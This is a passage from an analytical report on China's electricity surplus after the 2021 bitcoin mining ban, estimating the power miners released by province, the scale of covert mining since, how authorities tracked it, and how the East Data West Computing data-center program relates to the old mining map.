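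By December 2025 Sichuan had more than 100 GW of hydropower and was sending about a third of its electricity to other provinces, according to Xinhua's *China's Sichuan breaks 100 mln-kw mark in hydropower installed capacity* (2025). Demand inside the province also grew, as battery makers expanded in Yibin and producers of polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, expanded in Leshan, both partly because of the hydropower. New factories like these could explain why George and colleagues found no fall in Sichuan's electricity use after the ban. Planners are also preparing a line to bring power from southern Xinjiang to Sichuan and neighboring Chongqing, according to Xinhua's *新疆：戈壁滩上绿能涌* (2026). This suggests that they don't expect Sichuan to have a surplus all year.

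A seasonal surplus remains, and it shows up in prices. Chuantou Energy, a listed Sichuan power producer, received an average of 0.206 yuan per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Chuan Investment Energy* (2026). 中财网 reported that it received 0.271 yuan in the first half of 2026, 2.5% less than a year earlier. The average for the first half of 2025 must therefore have been about 0.278 yuan. Chuantou sold nearly two-thirds of its 2025 output between July and December. (Judging by the company's revenue, GMT8 Press prints the volumes ten times too high, but the proportions hold.) The average for those six months therefore works out at about 0.17 yuan, 40% less than in the first half.

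The low price means power is plentiful from summer into autumn. The price doesn't show how much water the dams spill, partly because Sichuan's pricing rules make power cheaper in the wet season.

### Yunnan

Yunnan was already short of power when it cracked down on miners in June 2021. According to Morgan Stanley figures that Barrett cites, the province's hydropower supply in April was 11% lower than two years earlier, while demand had risen 30% during the year. Yunnan also had to supply Guangdong, the manufacturing province on the south coast, which got about 30% of its electricity from Yunnan's dams. Guangdong had begun rationing power to factories in May.

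Much of the new demand came from aluminum smelters, which use a strong electric current to separate the metal from its oxide. Power makes up more than 40% of their costs. Yunnan had three smelters in 2019 and eight by June 2021, when they used 18% of the province's electricity output.

Yunnan's aluminum smelters now draw about 10.4 GW on average, according to an estimate based on two official figures. Generating the electricity for a tonne of Yunnan aluminum emits 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Yunnan Daily's *云南绿色铝产业延续良好增长态势* (2026), and generating a kilowatt-hour there emits 0.13 kilograms, according to the same newspaper's *绿电筑基加快转型 云南工业向新向绿* (2026). A tonne of aluminum therefore takes about 13,800 kilowatt-hours, and the province had 6.6 million tonnes of annual smelting capacity running in mid-2026. The province's crypto miners had used 0.4 GW by the hashrate method, or 2.4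 GW if George and colleagues are right.

One company, Hongqiao, had moved 2.18 million tonnes of smelting capacity to Yunnan by the end of 2025, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *绿电消费强约束时代来临* (2026). That capacity needs about 3.4 GW. Yunnan plans to have 8.3 million tonnes in total, and the part not yet running would need another 2.7 GW.

Drought interrupted this growth. Yunnan ordered its smelters to cut their power use in September 2022, February 2023 and November 2023, with some having to cut around 40% in the February round. Sudden cuts are hard on smelters because the molten metal in their cells can solidify within hours. The authorities would not have imposed such cuts if they had unused power that could reach the smelters, so the grid had none of the miners' power left over, at least in the dry seasons of those years.

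Demand has kept rising since. According to Yunnan Daily's *云南省加快推进能源保供和绿色低碳转型* (2026), electricity use within Yunnan grew by nearly 11 TWh, or 7.9%, in the first half of 2026. That increase averages 2.5 GW, so Yunnan added at least as much demand in a year as the ban had released there, even by the higher estimate. Power use rose by 10.1% in the aluminum industry and by 33.5% among battery makers. Generation grew by about 9 TWh, less than the growth in local demand.

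Supply has changed just as much. Yunnan had less than 13 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2021. By November 2026 it had 83.6 GW, slightly more than its 83.4 GW of hydropower, according to Xinhua's *云南新能源装机规模首次超过水电* (2026). Solar and wind farms help most between November and May, when the rivers are low. From June to October they add to supply that is already plentiful, and at midday solar farms may compete with dams for transmission lines and customers. Yunnan's nearly 8 GW of storage can shift some of that power to the evening but can't hold it until winter.

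### The small dams that sold to miners

Any power the ban stranded was most likely at the stations that had sold directly to miners. Those with a decent grid connection could start selling to the grid company, even if the wet-season price was low. Those with only a private line had to find another customer within reach, spill the water, or break the law by continuing to supply covert miners, as some did.

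The provincial figures don't separate these stations from the large dams, so their unsold output can only be inferred. It can't be more than the miners had used. If Yunnan's 246 stations had supplied all of the province's mining load, each would have provided an average of between 1.6 MW (by the hashrate method) and 10 MW (by the electricity study). Sichuan's mines used up to about 3.2 GW in summer, but that included large sites on the public grid, whose power other customers could easily take over. Small dams in the two provinces therefore probably have well below 3 GW still stranded, even in a wet July. This power is scattered over hundreds of valleys, and most of it disappears by November.

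### Xinjiang

Xinjiang exported 130.8 TWh of electricity to other provinces in the first nine months of 2026, a fifth more than a year earlier, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻 (*今年前三季度新疆外送电量超1300亿千瓦时 同比增长超20%*, 2026). The increase averages 3.4 GW, more than the 2.9 GW that the hashrate method gives for all of Xinjiang's mines.

Nearly nine-tenths of the exports went over three long-distance lines. The largest runs about 3,300 kilometers to Anhui from Zhundong, the coal district that shut its crypto mines in June 2021. It opened in 2019, so for two years the crypto mines and the eastern cities drew power from the same coalfield. In the first nine months of 2026 it carried an average of 8.2 GW. A line from Hami to Zhengzhou carried 5.4 GW, and one from Hami to Chongqing, which opened in 2025, carried 4.2 GW.

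That doesn't prove the miners' coal power went east. Wind and solar farms supplied 41% of the exports in 2026, and most of those farms didn't exist in 2021. Local industry may also have used some of the released power, since George and colleagues found that Xinjiang's consumption fell by only 0.6 GW after the ban. But the coal plants at Zhundong still had another outlet when the miners left, because a 12 GW line already ran nearby.

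### Inner Mongolia

Inner Mongolia closed its mines to save energy, so its planners wanted the coal plants to burn less rather than find new customers. George and colleagues found a fall in fossil generation, which suggests that this happened at first. But the 6.58 TWh a year that officials expected to save is small compared with the region's power trade with other provinces. In 2025, Inner Mongolia, Yunnan, Xinjiang and Sichuan each exported over 100 TWh more than they imported, according to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026). That is an average of at least 11.4 GW for each province, about twice what all of China's bitcoin mines had used.

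New industry has also overtaken the mines in power use. According to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), data centers in the city of Ulanqab alone used 4.3 TWh in 2025 and will use an estimated 9 TWh in 2026, which is more than all the closed mines in the region used. Most of this demand arrived years after the mines closed, and the city plans to meet further growth with up to 10 GW of new wind and solar power, so the data centers are not simply running on power the miners left.

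Spare coal capacity in the north now has little to do with mining. China had another 206 GW of coal plants under construction in January 2026 (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China’s CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026*), and the energy regulator has told provinces to strictly limit new ones where they already have enough. A large customer in Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia could probably buy coal power all year round even if miners had never been there.

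### The newer surplus of wind and solar power

Like small dams, wind and solar farms lose surplus power unless batteries store it. Official figures show that these losses are growing. Some western regions curtailed more than 5% of their potential wind and solar output in 2025, according to 李's *1360 号文与我国新能源消纳政策的系统性升级*. SMM's *PV 91.2%! National New Energy Grid Connection and Consumption in March 2026* (2026) reported that China's solar farms delivered 91.2% of their potential output that month, so 8.8% was wasted.

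The real losses are probably higher, because the official rate counts only output lost for "system reasons" and leaves out some losses related to market trading and grid-connection terms. Myllyvirta tried to estimate the total with a model that uses past output and the weather at the plants to predict how much wind and solar farms would have generated if the curtailment rate had stayed constant. In the first quarter of 2026, they generated 170 TWh less than predicted. That is an average shortfall of 79 GW, about 14 times the power the miners gave up.

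This method treats nearly everything that the weather can't explain as curtailment. If newer farms are on poorer sites or break down more often, for example, the model would count the lost output as curtailment too. But even if only a quarter of the shortfall was curtailment, that would be about 20 GW.

After adjusting for weather, Myllyvirta found that output per unit of capacity had fallen most in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and the northeastern province of Liaoning. Winter is difficult for the grid there because many coal plants also provide heat and have to keep running even when the wind is strong.

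By a rough calculation, Xinjiang may be wasting about as much wind and solar power as its miners once drew from all sources, although the wasted power is intermittent and the mines ran around the clock. The region had 184 GW of wind and solar capacity in September 2026. If those plants deliver 15% of their capacity on average, which is plausible for a mostly solar fleet, they supply about 28 GW. A curtailment rate of 5% would then waste an average of 1.5 GW, and a rate of 10% would waste 3.1 GW.

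Analysts disagree about the cause. Global Energy Monitor (2026) blames transmission bottlenecks and inflexible power markets. Myllyvirta thinks the main problem is how companies run the coal plants and the grid. Most coal plants sell fixed amounts at fixed prices under long contracts, so they gain nothing by cutting output when it is windy. Provinces also agree on most of their power trade a year ahead, before anyone knows how windy a given day will be.

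The figures for Xinjiang's export lines support Myllyvirta's view. The three lines can carry 28 GW but averaged 17.8 GW, or 64%. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since lines need maintenance and the newest one is still building up its load. A line can also be full at some hours even if its average is lower. Still, the lines had about 10 GW of unused capacity on average in a year when the region was curtailing wind and solar power.

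If contracts are the main problem, the surplus could shrink without any new lines. The government wants a power system that can absorb large amounts of wind and solar by 2027. Global Energy Monitor found that wind and solar farms have supplied only about a fifth of the electricity on China's long-distance ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines since 2021. Coal plants and large dams supply most of the rest, and developers plan to build 40 GW of coal plants alongside 11 further lines.

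Batteries can turn part of the surplus into steadier power. Xinjiang's grid had 25.1 GW of storage by the end of September 2026, nearly double the amount a year earlier, according to Xinhua. The batteries can run at full output for about three and a half hours, long enough to save midday solar power for the evening but not to cover a calm, cloudy week.

A large user can also now connect directly to a wind or solar farm, with a stronger legal basis than the miners had for their private lines. By September 2026, 24 provinces had issued rules for direct lines that supply renewable power to a nearby customer. Xinhua's *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (2026) reported that officials had approved 12 such projects for computing facilities. A company can therefore get stranded power legally for ordinary computing if it applies and is approved.

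### What the power costs

Prices give a rough idea of where power is plentiful, but the price a plant receives is different from the price a customer pays. China guarantees wind and solar farms a price for part of their output. In Xinjiang, that price is 0.25 or 0.262 yuan per kilowatt-hour for existing farms, and new ones must bid between 0.15 and 0.262 yuan, according to Soochow Securities (2025), in *公用事业行业跟踪周报*. Yunnan's auction for 2027 set much higher prices, 0.331 yuan for solar and 0.335 yuan for wind, 中财网 reported. Both were well above the prices in the previous two rounds, which is consistent with demand catching up with supply in the province.

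| Region | Yuan per kWh | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 0.206 (about 0.17 in July–December) | Average that Chuantou received in 2025 |
| Yunnan | 0.331–0.335 | Guaranteed price for new solar and wind farms, 2027 |
| Xinjiang | 0.15–0.262 | Bidding range for new wind and solar farms |
| Western Inner Mongolia | 0.283 | Benchmark price for coal plants |
| Inner Mongolia | from about 0.35 | Price that customers such as data centers pay |

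Only the last row shows what a customer pays. Buyers on the public grid pay transmission fees and surcharges on top of what the plant receives. Miners avoided these charges by using private lines. At 0.35 yuan, or about 5.2 US cents, power in Inner Mongolia is cheap for a data center and available all year. Sichuan's power is even cheaper at the dam, but only for part of the year.

### What is left in each province

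The table gives estimates of released power based on hashrate first, with George and colleagues' estimates in brackets. The amounts still in surplus are rough judgments, except where they follow from the calculations above.

| Province | Power released (GW) | Main later users | Still surplus in 2026 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan | 0.8 in spring, 3.2 at the summer peak (no fall in use) | Eastern provinces, battery and polysilicon factories, air conditioning | Water at small dams with weak or no grid connections, probably well below 3 GW together with Yunnan's | Roughly June to October, little in a drought |
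| Yunnan | 0.4 (2.4) | Aluminum smelters, battery factories, Guangdong | Water at small dams, possibly some midday solar power | June to October |
| Xinjiang | 2.9 (0.6) | Eastern and central provinces, probably some local industry | Spare coal capacity; wind and solar power, perhaps 1.5 to 3 GW on average | Coal all year; wind and solar in bursts, with heavy losses in winter |
| Inner Mongolia | 0.7 (3.9) | Other provinces, later data centers | Spare coal capacity; wind and solar power, amount uncertain | Coal all year; wind and solar in bursts, with heavy losses in winter |

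## Covert mining after the ban and how it was found

Bitcoin miners soon took back some of the power they had given up. Covert mines, which continued or resumed operating in China after the 2021 ban, probably drew about 2.3 GW in mid-2026, more than two-fifths of what miners used before the ban. Foreign analysts and the Chinese authorities have both spent years looking for these mines. The analysts roughly estimated their total power use within months but could seldom locate them. The authorities could trace individual internet connections and electricity accounts, and they found thousands of small miners, but gigawatts of mining continued.

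### The false zero of summer 2021

Cambridge Judge Business School reported in May 2022 that its figure for China's share of world hashrate had jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22.29%, or 30.47 EH/s, in September. The researchers get miners' locations from mining pools, so a miner in Sichuan who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or other relay server in Frankfurt counts as German.

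The researchers doubted that miners could have found or built hidden sites for so many machines in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept mining behind foreign relays and switched to relays inside China once they felt safer. Miners have a financial reason to prefer a nearby relay. If a winning block takes too long to reach the rest of the network, another miner's block may reach it first, and the miner who sent the late block earns nothing for it.

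The network totals support this explanation. Cambridge's US figures for August (42.74 EH/s, or 35.40%) imply a global hashrate of about 121 EH/s, and its Chinese figures for September imply about 137 EH/s. Global hashrate thus rose by about 16 EH/s, while China's appeared to rise by 30. Unless miners elsewhere switched off many machines between the two months, at least 14 EH/s of China's September hashrate was already running in August, but Cambridge had attributed it to other countries. At 63.6 J/TH, the average efficiency for 2021, those machines drew about 0.9 GW.

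In January 2022, Cambridge's map still showed some machines in the wrong place. It attributed 3.06% of world hashrate to Germany and 1.97% to Ireland, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either country. Together, these shares amount to about 9 EH/s, or 0.6 GW. The machines' actual locations are unknown, and some may have been in China.

China's share in January 2022 was 21.11%, slightly lower than in September. Its hashrate had risen to about 40 EH/s, but the rest of the world's had grown faster.

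### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The most widely used recent figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the American mining company Luxor. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the method as a weighted blend of pool data, trade in mining machines, and the spread of firmware, the software that controls each machine. The trade data help locate miners who hide where they are, because a dealer may know that a shipment went to Xinjiang even if the machines later connect through Singapore. But buyers can resell or move the machines, and the estimates also depend on how analysts weight each kind of data.

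In October 2025, Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* put China at 14.1% of world hashrate, or about 145 EH/s. The following month, the cryptocurrency data company CryptoQuant gave Reuters a higher estimate of 15% to 20%, which would be 155 to 206 EH/s with the network at about 1,030 EH/s. The lowest and highest estimates differ by about 60 EH/s, so at an efficiency of 20 J/TH, the power drawn by miners in China is uncertain by about 1.2 GW.

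The latest estimate, from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), is that China had 12.2% of global hashrate, or about 115 EH/s, in June 2026. It still ranked third, behind the United States and Russia. Philpot's estimate was 125 EH/s in the first-quarter edition and 120 EH/s in the second. All three figures are multiples of five, so the analysts probably rounded them, and a change of 5 EH/s between quarters means little.

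Philpot partly blames enforcement in Xinjiang for China's 8% decline over the year to June 2026. Bitcoin's price explains the fall since January at least as well. It had dropped by about half from its October 2025 peak, and miners worldwide were switching off old machines. World hashrate fell by 12% between the first- and third-quarter editions, while China's fell by 8%, so China's share rose from 11.7% to 12.2%.

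The June figure also dates from a low point in the network's hashrate, which had recovered to nearly 1,100 EH/s by late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second*. If China had kept its 12.2% share, it would have been running about 134 EH/s by then.

Outsiders can make such estimates only because mining machines, unlike AI accelerators, have to report to a pool. The estimates cover only China as a whole. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) points out that the public data contain no regional breakdown for the country. Before the ban, Cambridge could track machines as they moved between provinces with the seasons.

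### How much power that is

The calculation is the same as for the pre-ban mines, but with more efficient machines:

115 EH/s × 20 J/TH = 2,300 MW, or 2.3 GW

The efficiency figure of 20 J/TH assumes a mixture of modern and old machines. Philpot's second-quarter edition gives 14 to 17 J/TH for modern machines and 25 or more for old ones. If all the covert machines ran at 15 J/TH, they would draw 1.7 GW, and at 25 J/TH they would draw 2.9 GW. Cooling and losses would add to each figure.

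Cheap electricity could push the true figure toward the upper end, because it keeps old machines profitable. In mid-2026 a miner earned roughly $32 a day for each thousand TH/s. A machine running at 25 J/TH uses 600 kilowatt-hours a day to produce that much hashrate, so it earns about 5.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly what a data center in Inner Mongolia pays for power. A machine at 30 J/TH earns only 4.4 cents and would lose money there. It could still make a profit beside a wind or solar farm in Xinjiang that sold it power at the 2 to 4 cents the grid pays such farms.

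| Date | Source | China's share | EH/s | Assumed J/TH | GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2021 | Cambridge | 0% | 0 (really at least 14 in August) | 63.6 | 0 (really at least 0.9) |
| September 2021 | Cambridge | 22.3% | 30 | 63.6 | 1.9 |
| January 2022 | Cambridge | 21.1% | 40 | 63.6 | 2.5 |
| October 2025 | Hashrate Index | 14.1% | 145 | 20 | 2.9 |
| November 2025 | CryptoQuant | 15–20% | 155–206 | 20 | 3.1–4.1 |
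| First quarter of 2026 | Philpot | 11.7% | 125 | 20 | 2.5 |
| June 2026 | Philpot | 12.2% | 115 | 20 | 2.3 |

China's covert hashrate nearly tripled between January 2022 and June 2026, but its power use hardly changed because each hash now takes about a third as much energy as it did in 2022. Covert mining may have shrunk and grown again between those dates. Reports of a mining "comeback" in 2025 describe a real increase in machines, but miners were still drawing only a little over half of the 5.3 GW they drew in April 2021.

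### Xinjiang's surplus and empty data centers

Reuters interviewed miners in China for a November 2025 report. One, who gave only the surname Wang, had started mining in Xinjiang in late 2024. Wang said that a lot of the region's energy could not be sent elsewhere, so people used it for mining, and that new mines were being built.

That account fits the region's growing surplus of wind and solar power. But a mine that ran only in windy or sunny hours would leave costly machines idle for much of the year, so the Xinjiang mines probably also use coal power, at least at night and in calm weather.

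Throughout 2025, people in the supply chain also told TheMinerMag that brokers and distributors were sending large batches of mining machines to sites in Xinjiang. TheMinerMag could not confirm this, partly because the region covers 1.6 million square kilometers, about a sixth of China.

Reuters found firmer evidence in the accounts of Canaan, one of the largest makers of mining machines. Canaan earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the share passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025. The ban does not stop Chinese companies from making or selling mining machines, so Canaan had no need to hide these sales. The Chinese share is not a direct measure of covert mining, though, because it can also rise when sales elsewhere fall, and Chinese customers may have sent some of the machines abroad.

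Reuters also linked the revival to data centers. Some local governments had built more than they could fill, and miners used the spare space and electricity. An underused data center hides a mine much better than a shed beside a dam does, because constant heavy power use is normal there. It also already has cooling and a large grid connection. The owner, who may have debts and no other customers, gets some income. This is the reverse of the conversion people usually have in mind, in which a mine becomes a data center. It is not known how much of China's covert hashrate is in such buildings.

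Bloomberg (2021) reported in November that miners were posing as data researchers and storage facilities to stay in business. Miners had also used this disguise before the ban.

### The Xinjiang inspections of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, officials inspected mines in Xinjiang, and many miners switched off. A large hidden load seemed to vanish within days, but analysts' estimates of its size differed by a factor of five, even though they were watching the network at the time.

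Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan who now runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, posted on December 13 that mines in Xinjiang were under renewed scrutiny. He soon added that the network had lost about 100 EH/s, or 8%, in a day and that at least 400,000 machines in China had shut down. In *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, Harper (2025) reported that several industry sources had confirmed the shutdowns. One of them also put the loss at 100 EH/s and described an extended inspection ordered by the central government.

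An 8% fall in hashrate in one day is weak evidence if the hashrate is estimated from how often miners find blocks. They find about 144 a day, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 12 (the square root of 144), which is also 8%. A weekly average has a typical error of about 3%. Harper notes that the seven-day average fell 5.6% after December 12, from 1,125 to 1,062 EH/s. That fall was probably not due to chance alone, but it doesn't show where the machines were.

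TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* used a better method, comparing the running estimates that pools publish of the hashrate connected to them. These estimates depend much less on luck and can show which pools' customers went offline. Pools that mainly serve North America lost the most. Foundry USA lost about 180 EH/s within hours, and Foundry and Luxor together lost about 200 EH/s. A cold snap had hit the United States that weekend, and miners there were cutting their power use.

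Pools of Chinese origin, such as Antpool, F2Pool and SpiderPool, together lost about 100 EH/s. This matches Kong's figure, but these pools have customers in many countries, including the United States. By December 17, most large pools had recovered, and their combined hashrate was only about 20 EH/s lower than before the drop. A day later, SpiderPool was the only large pool with a lasting loss, also of about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag concluded that this loss was a more realistic measure of the Xinjiang shutdown. At 20 J/TH, 20 EH/s would require 0.4 GW.

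Another problem with Harper's figure of 1.3 to 1.63 GW is that it treats the Antminer S19, a common older machine, as the standard for Xinjiang. If 400,000 machines used 1.3 GW, each would draw 3.25 kW, which is right for an S19. But to produce 100 EH/s, each would have to run at 250 TH/s, about two and a half times what an S19 can do. Drawing 3.25 kW at that speed would mean an efficiency of 13 J/TH, better than Philpot's range for modern machines. If the machines were S19s, 400,000 of them would have produced only about 40 EH/s.

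Kevin Zhang, a former vice president at Foundry, gave Harper more consistent estimates of up to 500,000 machines and 2 GW, including cooling and other equipment. At 100 EH/s, that works out to 20 J/TH. But these estimates still depend on the 100 EH/s figure, which the pool data don't support.

Philpot's estimate for China fell from 145 to 125 EH/s after the inspections, which matches the 20 EH/s drop given by TheEnergyMag. Both rely on pool data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. Philpot also repeats the figure of 400,000 machines, which would mean an average of 50 TH/s each, half the speed of an S19.

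The lasting loss may understate how many mines the inspectors affected. TheEnergyMag thinks some miners could have switched off for the weekend to avoid attention and then restarted. The pools would have recorded a brief dip, easily confused with the American one. Other miners may have stopped because they were losing money. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025), published days before the inspections became public, reported that mining revenue had recently touched a record low.

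Miners of other coins may have suffered more. The hashrate of Litecoin, a smaller currency that is mined with different machines, fell by about 20% on the same Monday and had barely recovered by the end of the week. Tracking only Bitcoin would have missed that part of the load.

The miners' own advertising seems to have drawn the inspectors. Harper's sources said the investigation targeted operators who had promoted their mines on social media such as TikTok and Rednote. TheEnergyMag also suspects that public bragging set off the inspections. The central bank had met with 12 other bodies about virtual currencies on November 28, according to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (2025), but the meeting was about trading, and nothing shows that it led to the inspections.

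### Tracing miners through the internet

Chinese authorities have information that foreign analysts lack. Science and Technology Daily reported in January 2022 that the authorities had divided the search for covert mining among several agencies after the 2021 ban. Market regulators checked company registrations, electricity agencies looked for abnormal consumption, telecom agencies examined network traffic, and banks watched for unusual flows of money.

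The network search starts from the mining pools. The larger pools use well-known internet addresses, so telecom officials can list the addresses in their province that exchange data with a pool and find out which customers they belong to. Fortune explained in October 2021 that this can lead investigators to the customers' electricity accounts.

Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, used this method in 2021 and found 4,502 addresses involved in mining, about a fifth of which belonged to public bodies. The miners used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, a constant load of 10.8 megawatts or about 0.01% of the province's demand. That averages 2.4 kilowatts per address, less than one typical mining machine draws. In neighboring Zhejiang, investigators suspected mining at public expense at 184 addresses and published photographs of seized equipment.

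The energy figure for Jiangsu may be too low. Officials measured pool traffic of 136.77 megabits a second. The equipment seller D-Central's rule of thumb is 15,000 machines per 100 megabits, so that traffic could support about 20,000 machines drawing 60 MW. This comparison is rough because other kinds of mining may use more data. By either figure, the mining in Jiangsu was tiny compared with the mines that had closed in the west.

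The security company Qihoo 360 ran a similar search nationwide. CoinDesk reported that it found an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021, mostly in the coastal provinces of Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong. The miners mainly used home broadband, business lines and data centers. If each address had drawn as much power as the average one in Jiangsu, the total would have been about 0.26 GW, but Cambridge's figures imply around 2 GW or more of covert Bitcoin mining that autumn and winter.

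The gap most likely exists because one address can represent anything from a single computer to an entire mine. A mine with thousands of machines may use one internet line, and a VPN or private relay can completely hide its connection to the pool. Counting addresses therefore worked well for finding careless miners in cities but poorly for measuring how much electricity mining used.

The search for covert mining also picked up people who didn't know they were mining. In November 2021 higher authorities told Peking University that some of its computers were mining (Peking University, 2021). The university found that most of them had been infected with malicious software that mined coins for someone else, often because users had chosen weak passwords. Such infections waste electricity and take up investigators' time, but they are unrelated to hidden industrial loads.

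The authorities also tried to cut miners off from mining pools. In late November 2021, DNS poisoning kept Chinese users from reaching some of the largest pools. The domain name system (DNS) translates a site's name into a numerical address, and poisoning it means supplying a wrong address. Miners can get around this with a VPN or by entering the correct address directly. Blocking may even make the remaining miners harder to find, because they are the ones who have learned to hide their traffic.

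### Electricity meters

A miner can disguise internet traffic more easily than electricity use. A three-kilowatt machine running nonstop uses 72 kilowatt-hours a day, and its load barely changes between day and night, which stands out in a house or small shop. By the autumn of 2021, China's main grid company was getting better at spotting such patterns among homes and businesses, according to The Block. Some miners responded by running their machines for only part of the week, and others found electricity elsewhere.

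Meters are less useful for finding mines where a large, steady load is normal. A mine inside a data center or factory doesn't stand out, because the grid company's bill shows how much power the customer bought but not how it was used. A mine on a private line from a small dam may not appear in the grid company's records at all. To find it, someone would have to visit the site or notice that the dam was selling less power to the grid than the river's flow should have allowed.

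Yunnan ordered 246 hydropower stations to stop supplying bitcoin miners. In December 2021 the provincial energy bureau said that illegal supply to miners from small and midsize stations had fallen to zero, which would save an estimated 2 TWh a year. That is an average of 0.23 GW, or a little under 1 MW per station. The estimate leaves out mines with other sources of power, but it is much closer to the 0.4 GW that the hashrate method gives for Yunnan than to the 2.4 GW that George and colleagues found in provincial electricity data.

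### Inspections, tips and pledges

In November 2021, China's planning agency announced a new phase of the campaign. According to Caixin's *China Sketches Out Next Phase in Crypto Mining Crackdown* (2021), this phase would focus on industrial-scale mines and on state-owned organizations that took part in mining. The agency also promised tougher penalties for companies that mined with cheap residential electricity.

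Guiyang, the capital of the southwestern province of Guizhou, set up a hotline where the public could report mining confidentially. Global Times' *Local authorities in China crack down on virtual currency mining* (2021) lists what residents could report, including mines disguised as data centers or internet cafes and landlords who rented space to miners. Neighbors can hear the fans, and an electrician or security guard at a data center can see that the racks hold mining machines, which a meter can't show. But a hotline depends on someone being close enough to notice, which is much less likely in the Xinjiang desert than in a city.

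In 2022, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization drew up a pledge for data-center operators, who had less than three weeks to check their halls and sign it. The pledge also committed them to use technical measures to stop their customers from mining and to accept routine inspections.

A pledge like this mainly helps against customers who mine without the operator's knowledge, because an operator who has knowingly rented a hall to miners will sign it anyway. Penalties are also less of a deterrent to a half-empty data center in a poor region than to a busy one in Shanghai. Reuters' account of data centers housing miners suggests that the national ban on mining under a data center's name did not end the practice.

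### What the searches missed, and for how long

By the end of 2021 China had basically cleared its large mines, according to Science and Technology Daily. Yet Cambridge's figure for January 2022 implies about 2.5 GW of covert mining. Both could be true if the machines were spread across many small sites, and Cambridge named small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity as the main ways miners hid. But 2.5 GW would fill 250 sites of 10 MW each, or 2,500 sites of 1 MW, so at the very least the searches had missed many medium-sized mines.

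Some of the mines in Xinjiang in 2025 were probably large. Even TheEnergyMag's low estimate of 20 EH/s would take about 100,000 machines at 200 TH/s each, more than the 80,000 at the Heishui mine in Sichuan at its peak. Wang had been mining in the region for about a year when Reuters published its report. If other miners started around the same time, mining drew several hundred megawatts for about a year before the December inspections.

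The authorities may have known about these mines. TheEnergyMag believes that officials tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as operators kept quiet. Harper writes that favoritism toward people close to the Communist Party allowed pockets of mining to survive. Neither cites documents as evidence, but officials had protected miners before. In November 2021, the party's discipline commission accused Xiao Yi, a former official in Jiangxi province, of abusing his power to bring in and support mining companies, and of taking bribes.

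Local governments also had financial reasons not to look closely. A mine could buy surplus power from a plant that had no other buyer, or rent an empty data center. The officials best placed to notice a mine were often the ones who would lose money by closing it. The survival of covert mining is therefore better evidence that local officials can keep a large electricity load out of public view than that the central government could not find one if it tried.

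The speed of the December shutdown supports this reading. Searching so large a region for mines would have taken inspectors weeks, but many operators switched off within days, some of them voluntarily. Either the officials already knew where the mines were, or the operators thought they did.

廖 and 夏 (2026) note in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* that the February 2026 notice renewing the ban keeps most of the existing rules on virtual currencies, largely in the wording of a 2021 notice. Four months after the notice, China's estimated share of world hashrate was slightly higher than in January.

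## The East Data West Computing program compared with the old mining map

On May 24, 2021, three days after a State Council committee called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, four national agencies issued a plan to build data centers in China's energy-rich inland regions. Despite the timing, there is little evidence that the state took cheap western power from miners and gave it to data centers. The program was in preparation before the crackdown, and some of its sites were already ten years old. Xinjiang and Yunnan, two of the four main mining provinces, got no hub, although they account for about three-fifths of the power the ban released. Inner Mongolia is the only place that had many mines and now has very large AI campuses, and the biggest of those opened about four years after the mines closed.

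### A program older than the ban

*Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025) traces the idea to Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with cool weather and plenty of hydropower. In 2011 Li Zhanshu, then a leader there, proposed a new development zone called Gui'an, which later attracted data centers from Apple, Huawei and Tencent. China Telecom also started building that year at Horinger, just south of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. By June 2018 the company had six data centers running there with over 300,000 servers, according to China Services Info's *Data centers start construction in Horinger* (2018). Bitcoin mining was still growing in the region at that time.

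The program began with a December 2020 proposal for a national system of data centers from the NDRC, the cyberspace administration, the industry ministry and the energy administration. The same four agencies set out the details in May in *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案* (2021), which does not mention cryptocurrency mining. Carbon Brief covered the plan and the mining crackdown in the same weekly digest, but as separate measures. They shared a motive, since the NDRC also wanted data centers to use less energy.

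The agencies chose eight hub regions. Four contain most of the users: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The agencies picked the other four, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, for their renewable energy and climate. Within each hub, companies are supposed to concentrate large data centers in one or two designated clusters, for a total of ten clusters.

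The government approved the Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou hubs in December 2021, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's economic planners launch four more national data center clusters*. It approved the rest in February 2022, when the program formally began. An official quoted by gov.cn said the program would promote green development in the west and make data centers more energy-efficient. According to Huld's *Eastern Data, Western Computing*, the NDRC expected the Beijing region to send data to Inner Mongolia and Gansu, the Shanghai region to Gansu and Chengdu-Chongqing, and the Guangdong region to Guizhou.

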